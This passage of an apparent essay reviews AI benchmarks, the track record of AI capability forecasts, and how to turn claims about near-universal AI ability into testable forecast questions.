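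Even a perfect score on either benchmark would not show that AI could automate a profession. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. In most jobs, people also have to find out what the task is, get information from colleagues and deal with the consequences of earlier decisions.

Some newer benchmarks deliberately cover fewer kinds of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to have the most impact, such as chip design and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for tracking the commercial value of new models, but it is less useful for measuring near-universal ability,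 which has to include fields where few customers would pay for the best AI. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, although it was well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's work.

### Code that passes tests and code that people use

Automatic grading is most common in programming. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model a real problem from an open-source software project and runs tests on its solution. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

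Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. To measure that inconsistency, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR counted a 68% approval rate as a full score. On that scale, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests.

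The models had only one attempt, but a human developer would usually revise a change after criticism. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, which were often about style or a project's own conventions. The study is therefore better evidence that test scores overstate how useful the models are than that AI can't write acceptable code.

Claims of acceleration depend partly on whether the gap between test scores and human judgment is growing. If the gap stays proportional to the scores, benchmarks overstate the level of ability but not its growth rate. In METR's data, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. But the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best at release. The AI judge's scores for freelance projects were inflated more for new models than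 for old ones, but the judge had been calibrated on the old ones. Neither result settles whether the gap is growing.

Other studies measure how AI affects the speed of people's work. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers, who worked on their own projects with or without AI tools. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The best models could already solve about half of SWE-bench Verified at the time, so neither benchmark scores nor the developers' impressions showed the slowdown.

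That result no longer describes current tools. METR reported in early 2026 that newer models probably do speed developers up, but that its method was no longer reliable. This was partly because keen AI users were reluctant to take part, and partly because many developers now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on one task a poor measure of total output. METR's *Notes* describes one alternative, an analysis of 5,305 records of its staff's work with coding agents, which aims to set an upper limit on the productivity gain.

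Developers in the early trial misjudged even the direction of the effect, which is a reason for caution about self-reported speedups, including the twelvefold one from Anthropic's staff. Even with an accurate estimate of coding speed, we would not know how much sooner finished software would be released, because a release also depends on testing, coordination and decisions about what to build.

### Learning from experience

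Epoch AI tests whether AI can improve with experience, as a new employee might over the first three months. Models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex and fairly obscure board game, ten times in a row. They can take notes between attempts, and only the last two attempts count. Each of those two is worth up to 21 points, one for each objective completed. An experienced person needs two to four hours for one attempt.

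Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) found little evidence that models learned from experience, and the models scored far below expert players. At first, this seemed to support the view that learning on the job is a basic weakness of current AI.

Within three months, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that lists one researcher's reports. It exploited a single powerful card that lets players bypass much of the game. The best human player in the comparison group had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure general learning, not whether a model could find one trick.

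The improvement persisted without the card. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the best models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the top players. To isolate the effect of practice, Epoch AI also gives each model only two attempts and compares the result with its score after ten. In July, models scored about the same or worse with ten attempts than with two. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten attempts in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more.

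These gains come from better notes, since playing the game does not change the model. Better notes may be enough for many jobs, because people also rely on written records. But Epoch AI tests only the first five days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25, and the human comparison is small, with 13 players who completed it. The benchmark shows that AI can learn a game over dozens of hours of play, which is much less than the months or years of experience an expert draws on.

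### Open problems and the pace of discovery

In mathematics, AI has recently done things that almost no human expert could. In November 2026, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed a computer-checked AI proof about Yang-Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. Linford reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026) that the written version is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI has not released it. The Yang-Mills problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Its "mass gap" part, which asks why the theory's lightest particle has mass, remains open.

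In the same month, a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, which had been open since 2008. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that the system used an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof by the third day. The result means that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, quantum computers can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers.

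These proofs rule out one argument doubters make, that AI can only recombine what people already know. They are weaker evidence about ordinary work, because a system can succeed at open problems without being reliable. If a system attempts 500 famous problems and solves 2% of them, it has made ten major discoveries, and a proof checker can separate them from the 490 failures. An accountant who got 2% of tax returns right would be useless, particularly if someone had to redo the returns to find out which were right.

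AI did much worse at a research problem where ideas have to be tested by experiment. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that method's improvement, despite using computing time worth thousands of dollars. This is only one comparison, and the human researchers had picked a problem on which they succeeded. Still, an SAR would have to invent such methods.

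Individual successes also reveal little about the overall rate of discovery. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, collected public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms and looked for a faster pace in 2026. It found the sharpest increase in reported software vulnerabilities:

| Software | Vulnerabilities reported in all of 2025 | Vulnerabilities reported in 2026 |
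|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

Counts of more serious vulnerabilities generally rose less. In the first half of 2026, the number of reported vulnerabilities was 45% higher than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited was only 10% higher. Attackers often exploit vulnerabilities months or years after disclosure, so the 10% figure may still rise.

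METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the change was hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics preprints roughly doubled between January and July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. METR therefore also checked several lists of important problems that mathematicians had drawn up before AI could solve them. AI had helped solve three of these problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, but METR considered this only weak evidence of a faster overall pace. This count predates the November proofs.

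METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms when it examined seven records of progress, including a chess program, file compression and contests to train small neural networks as fast as possible. Only two of the seven included contributions from AI, and neither showed a clear change of pace. METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported that even simple AI systems could improve on the best known solutions to such problems.

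Of the three areas, algorithms matter most for a rapid rise in AI capability, because the feedback loop is supposed to produce better algorithms. But AI companies keep many of their discoveries secret, so progress could be speeding up inside them without appearing in public records. METR's other explanations include heavy spending on the search for vulnerabilities, for which Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of AI use. If spending explains most of the difference, other fields could speed up once people invest as much in them.

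Academic science as a whole showed little sign of acceleration by mid-2026. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) analyzed a large collection of preprints and found that papers contained no more theorems, tables or figures than before. The error rate in mathematical theorems had not fallen since 2022. Output per author had grown, but mostly because papers had more co-authors.

### Do the gaps last?

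One interpretation of AI's mix of excellent and inadequate results is that it has lasting weaknesses that more training of the present kind won't remove. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists several areas where people keep a decisive advantage, including long projects, unfamiliar problems, learning from few examples and knowing when they are wrong. On this view, benchmark scores could keep rising for years without AI coming close to doing nearly all cognitive work.

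The weaknesses may instead be temporary and disappear in quick succession as general ability rises. An AI that almost meets the standard in a hundred occupations might need only a modest improvement to meet it in most of them. Hong and colleagues expect AI to take over more of Epoch AI's tasks as it reaches 100% on each.

Tasks that researchers have tested more than once are the best evidence for choosing between these views:

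| Task | Earlier result | Later result | Time between results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects | 2.5% automated | 15.8% automated | About 8 months |
| Winning the video game *Slay the Spire* at standard difficulty | Models struggled to win at all | Over 90% of games won | 6 months |
| Learning *Earthborne Rangers* | No gain from practice | Gain of two to five objectives | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's own work | Best average of 65% | Best average of 82% | Less than 1 month |

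The second interpretation fits these results better. Every gap in the table narrowed within months, including the failure to learn from practice, which had looked like a basic limitation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* itself finds that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level on a test to expert level or higher within one or two years. Based on results from 2025, it also describes solving unfamiliar puzzles as one of the more durable human advantages. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test of this kind, in the more favorable of two setups.

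Even where the gap has narrowed, models can remain far behind top human players. At the hardest setting of *Slay the Spire*, the best model wins 20% of games and top human players win an estimated 85%. On the sequel, which came out in 2026 and is less familiar to the models, GPT-6 Astra wins 35% at the hardest setting and top players win about 95%. Near-universal task ability requires matching the best people, so a score above 90% at standard difficulty doesn't meet the definition.

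The table is also biased towards gaps that close. Researchers often publish a new benchmark because current models do badly on it, which leaves scores much more room to rise than to fall. They are also more likely to repeat a test that is easy to score, and easy scoring helps developers train models on similar tasks. They rarely repeat tests of work that only an experienced person can judge. For example, METR's staff reviewed AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful, but there is no earlier or later result to compare this with, so it is unclear whether models are improving at this task.

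The remaining faults may also be harder to measure. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newest models "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He finds their weaknesses harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. Developers can most easily train against a fault they can describe exactly.

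The freelance projects give a rough idea of how long the gaps might take to close. Between the first and last results, the odds that AI could automate a project rose from about 1:39 to 1:5, a factor of 7.3 in eight months. If the odds kept multiplying at that rate, AI would automate half of the projects by early 2027 and 90% by about October 2027. This estimate relies on two data points, and part of the gain came from improvements to the setup, which can't be repeated indefinitely. On the other hand, it leaves out every model released since June 2026. Even at 90%, AI would do worse than the hired freelancer on 24 of the 240 projects, and few of those freelancers are among the best in the world in their fields.

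## Forecasts so far and how they have fared

Predicted dates for near-universal AI ability rest partly on forecasters' judgment, so their track record matters. Many predictions from the past two years can now be checked. Most forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and revenue, but people who said AI would soon match general human ability were mostly too early.

### Forecasts that were too low

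Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and it would have been more accurate to assume that anything they promised in six months would take 6 to 18.

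Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and published its programming forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In January 2026, Cotra made her own forecast of METR's time horizon.

| Forecaster and date | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
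|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | When will AI solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems? | About 2054 | September 2026, by Todd's count |
| Todd, 2025 | Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| LEAP superforecasters | Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
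| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Annualized revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | 17.4 hours by April, then reports of about 40 |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most of the panel's. He also expected a score of 97% in 2030, and AI nearly reached that score more than three years early.

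The programming forecast failed even faster. LEAP's experts expected the best score to reach 33% by the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached it shortly after the survey closed in December 2025. But the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. A reader of the institute's page pointed out that earlier models had each solved at most one problem but had solved three between them, so GPT-5.2's gain was smaller when measured against their combined result than against any single model's.

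Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. The 2054 date is the median from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. LEAP's experts were less pessimistic, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd gave 7% for December 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

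Cotra's forecast did better. Her 20th-to-80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours, so a time horizon of about a working week would be at its upper edge. By March she already considered the forecast much too conservative.

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right, at least about this.

### Why most forecasters were too slow

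Todd blames two mistakes for his early misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 2% to 4%. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is closer to one from 10% to 20%, because both double the success rate.

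LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon suggest that other forecasters made the first mistake too. The institute surveyed the panel from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the best published 80% time horizon at the start was 1.5 hours. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

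Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, METR's old estimate for the whole period since 2019. At the recent doubling time of 129 days, the time horizon would have reached about 6 hours by the end of the year, the figure Todd predicted. The panel's longer-term forecasts implied even slower growth. Its median dates for reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public, whereas the recent trend would reach it in early 2027.

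General pessimism about technology does not explain this. The Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on 38 near-term questions from an earlier tournament, all of which had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology.

People who followed AI closely did better over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the forecasts of 421 people, mostly recruited through the newsletter and social media account of the AI Digest, with results at the end of 2025:

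| Measure | Value at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, a test of simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, a cybersecurity test | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
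| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters expected a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd later predicted for the end of 2026. They were too optimistic only about SWE-bench Verified, and they underestimated revenue by almost half.

The forecasters' success in predicting the 2025 results does not show that their longer forecasts are right. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and that half predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected this later. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about general ability if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of it.

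### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027* is the most detailed of the forecasts that predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and found that measured progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so 13 months of progress in the scenario took 20 in reality. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data. Most of the scenario's descriptions of AI in 2025 were accurate, including its description of agents as impressive but unreliable.

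Individual measures varied widely:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- A leading company was worth $500 billion by October 2025, four months late.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the AI Futures Project had published.

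The time horizon has two grades because the published curve contained an error. A strict grader would use the lower grade, since readers in 2025 saw only the published curve. The overall figure also depends on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first. Counting every prediction equally instead gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. If events unfolded at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. But these dates assume that every part of the scenario runs equally late. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI's contribution to software research was behind schedule. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project judged that AI's effect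 on the pace of progress was five months ahead of schedule.

Other forecasters also expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that progress on METR's tasks was about 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. METR first measured a time horizon above eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, about half a year later than in that fast scenario.

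Members of the AI Futures Project made similar mistakes. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they report that two of them, including Daniel Kokotajlo, did worst on RE-Bench because they had predicted faster progress than occurred. A third did worst on SWE-bench Verified for the same reason.

### Claims that AI would soon match people

Public claims about general ability have a poorer record than forecasts of test scores. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses had a 2025 deadline:

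- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This failed by its own wording, since the best AI system that autumn matched paid professionals on only 2.5% of freelance projects.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The ledger counts this as missed.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The ledger also counts this as missed, but the wording leaves more room for argument. Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, so agents were doing paid work in at least one occupation.

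Five predictions are too few for a meaningful success rate, and the ledger is deliberately limited to the loudest ones. Its verdicts are harsher than Todd's partly because they depend on whether a prediction came true by its deadline, while Todd's depend on how late it was. A prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss in the ledger but as only slightly optimistic in Todd's scoring.

The deadline is near for OpenAI executives' claim that the company would have an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. Under its looser definition of AGI, OpenAI could declare success without a system that can do nearly every task.

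People have made premature claims of this kind since the field began. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes a 1965 prediction by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. These predictions show that leading experts have been wrong by decades about general ability, at a time when they had no measured trend to extrapolate. The archive collects only failed and undecided predictions, so it can't show how often such predictions fail.

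### What the November surprise implies

METR's November estimate surprised even people who expected fast progress. Lifland and colleagues now infer a 1.7-fold AI-driven pace, and they acknowledge that their August model gave this less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions.

A result this unlikely should lower confidence in the model, though by how much depends on how likely the result would be if the model were wrong. Suppose a 1.7-fold pace had a 4% chance if the model was broadly right and a 30% chance if it was wrong. Someone who was 90% sure in August that the model was broadly right would be about 55% sure after seeing that pace. Someone who started at 75% would fall to 29%.

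The surprise is also a reason to doubt the measurement. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were only 1.3 times what it had been, in which case the effect of AI would be even smaller. A forecaster who had good reasons for the August forecast should therefore estimate a present pace between that forecast and METR's central figure. Lifland and colleagues instead kept the simulations that matched the central figure, which gives METR's estimate full weight and the earlier forecast very little.

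The resulting median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is the weakest of the revised dates, because it relies on the structure of a model that had nearly ruled out what was then observed. The simpler extrapolations, which run from July 2027 to mid-2028, rely less on that structure, although several still depend on METR's estimate. A flawed model could predict progress that is too slow or too fast, so the surprise justifies a wider range of dates in both directions.

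The forecasters have also moved their dates by a year or more within a few months and could well do so again, which suggests a wide range of possible dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Eli Lifland moved his median date for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone than an SAR, from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. In November, Lifland and his colleagues forecast that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

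Mowshowitz argues that people should have made much of this revision earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, which he thinks made METR's finding predictable. If he is right, part of November's shift in opinion was a late response to older evidence.

### The pilot study on faster AI research

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about such an acceleration (METR, 2025). They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

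Participants then gave new estimates assuming that AI had passed various tests. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the two groups' medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, so they nearly agreed about what such a result would mean. Neither group thought that beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would be very informative, because many already expected it by 2027. In the AI Digest survey, the best RE-Bench score passed the human baseline by the end of 2025. No comparable result exists for month-long projects, and in June 2026 METR thought that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not automate research lasting several weeks.

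METR's estimate for Anthropic does not answer the pilot's question, because it covers only one company and uses a more recent, faster period as its baseline. Epoch AI found that the public frontier sped up 1.85-fold in 2024. If METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers' models, were a further speed-up, the pace would now be about 2.6 times the older pace. That is close to the threshold, but capability indices don't measure effective compute directly, and the faster pace would have to last two years.

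The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap did not close when participants assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. Many experts took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while superforecasters were split on this and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. The medians are only suggestive because the survey had 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

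### Expert panels and markets

LEAP's spring 2026 survey covered an AI system with close to near-universal task ability. The system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

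The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. With that chance included, the median expert would expect even odds by roughly the late 2050s. The survey also asked what panelists would say, which may lag behind what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrects how the institute had reported an earlier question of this type, after readers complained that it had blurred that distinction.

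The panel made these forecasts six months before METR's report. The experts on the panel have underestimated progress on nearly every benchmark question so far, and their time-horizon forecasts were well below the recent trend. Both are reasons to expect their AGI dates to move earlier. But the benchmark errors were a few years at most, except in mathematics, and correcting for them would not move a date in the 2050s to 2027.

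Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were closer to the recent trend. In March 2026, prices in the market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a 70% chance of a doubling time below 4.5 months and an 18% chance of one below 3 months. The later estimates of 3.6 to 4.2 months fall near the middle of that distribution. The market covers only the pace of progress on software tasks, not the date of general ability.

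### What people expect for 2027

Several prominent forecasters have published new dates since METR's report. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who doubts that a rapid rise is likely.

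| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | About 1 in 3 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 | 35 to 65% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research in 2027 | Slightly more likely than not |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | SAR in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
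| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion within about three years | 10 to 20% |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Christiano thinks AI may soon be able to drive its own development. He also thinks AI trained entirely inside a data center could outcompete people in the outside world, so a lack of practical experience would not hold it back for long. Kokotajlo similarly expects current weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data, to disappear quickly once AI research is automated.

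Mowshowitz considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility, but worries that some people now treat it as the default. He thinks past observations are too noisy to support a precise date.

Patel has long argued that models' inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, but he expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI will be able to improve itself.

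Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence in a software-only singularity, in which ten years of progress might happen in six months without more computing power or real-world data. He still makes ambitious forecasts for 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views are closer than the label "skeptic" suggests. Raising the probability of a rapid rise from 20% to 50% takes evidence four times as likely if the rise is coming as if it isn't. Reaching 50% from 10% takes evidence nine times as likely. A few clear results on the strength of the feedback loop could be strong enough evidence.

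Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their criticism of AI hype, argue that AI will transform society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because people and organizations adopt new tools slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they warn readers not to adopt this view merely because GPT-5 was a disappointment. Their argument is mostly about AI's effects, so a sudden rise in ability would not refute it unless the economy also changed quickly.

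Most of the short forecasts make the political assumption that nobody will deliberately slow development. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. The scenario's technical predictions, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, largely came true, while those about politics and culture mostly did not. A forecaster could therefore be right about how strongly AI speeds up AI research but wrong about the date if governments or companies decide to slow down.

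## Forecasts that would test a claim about the next few months

Forecasters who have read the same METR report put the chance of a rapid rise anywhere from 10% to more than 50%. Events in 2027 could settle much of this disagreement, but only if the forecasters agree beforehand on resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast came true.

### Turning a vague claim into a question

Consider the claim that AI will match experts at nearly everything within months. If AI falls short after six months, a believer can reply that "months" meant eighteen, that the failed tasks were unimportant, or that some company has a better model it hasn't released. A doubter has just as many ways out if AI does well. To make the claim testable, a forecaster has to make eight choices:

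| Part of the question | Choice | Excuse it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 31 December 2027 | "Months" meant longer |
| Task set | 600 new tasks, 20 from each of 30 non-physical occupations picked at random | Someone chose tasks that suit AI, or tasks that don't |
| Quality bar | As good as the expert's work on 90% of all tasks, and on at least 70% in every occupation | A high average hides a complete failure in one field |
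| Human comparison | Professionals in the top tenth of their occupation, with the usual time and materials | The people were beginners or in a hurry |
| Cost limit | The expert's normal fee for the task | The AI succeeded only at an absurd price |
| Unreleased models | Count if the judges can test them by the date | A company has something better in private |
| Judge | Other professionals, who don't know which work came from AI | The developer graded its own model |
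| Data source | Results that an independent testing group publishes within 60 days | Nobody can agree on which numbers to use |

The full question is: "On 31 December 2027, will an AI system exist that, for no more than the expert's fee, does work at least as good as a top-tenth professional's on 90% of 600 new tasks from 30 non-physical occupations, and on at least 70% of the tasks in each occupation?" This is much longer than the original claim, but a forecast of "yes" can turn out to be wrong.

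The minimum for each occupation is 70% because small samples are noisy. A system that could do 90% of the work in all 30 occupations would have only a 68% chance of succeeding on at least 18 of the 20 tasks in any given occupation. If the minimum were 18, the system would almost certainly miss it in at least one occupation by bad luck. With a minimum of 14, it has a 93% chance of meeting the minimum in all 30. A system that can do only half the tasks in an occupation has about a 6% chance of meeting the minimum there.

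The judges will also make mistakes. When METR asked software maintainers to review human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, the maintainers approved only 68%. The testing group should therefore include some pairs in which both pieces of work come from experts, to measure how often judges reject work that is good enough.

### How existing questions compare

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey question about general AI has most of these parts, such as a comparison with the top tenth of professionals and a cost limit. It covers every mainly non-physical occupation, which is stricter than a sample of 30. If AI failed in 5% of occupations, a random sample of 30 would include none of those occupations about a fifth of the time. But panelists decide the answer by opinion rather than by a test. They could disagree for years about a system that already exists, so the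 question is a poor guide to the next few months.

The AI Futures Project's test for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) has precise conditions, but nobody can run it. Forecasters can use it to explain what they mean, but they would need a separate, practical test to decide who was right.

Manifold's question on METR's doubling time is the easiest of these to settle because METR publishes the number it depends on. But a forecaster could get the doubling time right and still be badly wrong about how capable AI is at law or management.

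### Why one quarter of index data says little

A capability index is a natural source of early evidence because almost every major model gets a score. METR's fitted pace for Anthropic on the AECI is 29 points a year, up from about 15. Over three months, the index would rise about 7.3 points at the faster pace and about 3.8 at the slower one. A single score can easily be wrong by the 3.5-point difference, so it can't reliably show which pace is correct.

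The 95% intervals for Anthropic's recent models are about 8 points wide, which corresponds to a typical error of 2 points per score. A gain is the difference between two scores, so its typical error is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. Suppose an observer picks the faster pace whenever the gain is above the midpoint between the two predictions:

| Time | Gain at 15 points a year | Gain at 29 points a year | Chance of picking the wrong pace (2-point errors) | Chance of picking the wrong pace (3-point errors) |
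|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.75 | 7.25 | 27% | 34% |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 14.5 | 11% | 20% |
| 9 months | 11.25 | 21.75 | 3% | 11% |
| 12 months | 15 | 29 | 1% | 5% |

A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time, so three months of data is only a modest improvement on guessing. The last column is more realistic, because models also land above or below the trend and companies release them at irregular times. The range that Epoch AI forecast for new public models in November was almost 10 points wide, which fits a typical error of about 3 points. With an error of that size, it takes about nine months to reduce the chance of a mistake to one in ten. Ho and colleagues detected a doubled pace within two to three months in their simulation, but with frequent false alarms.

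Scoring more models would help only a little. Seven monthly scores over half a year give a slope only about a fifth more precise than the first and last scores alone, because scores from the middle of the period have little effect on the estimate of how steep the line is. If all the scores depend on the same few hard benchmarks, their errors are correlated and the improvement is even smaller.

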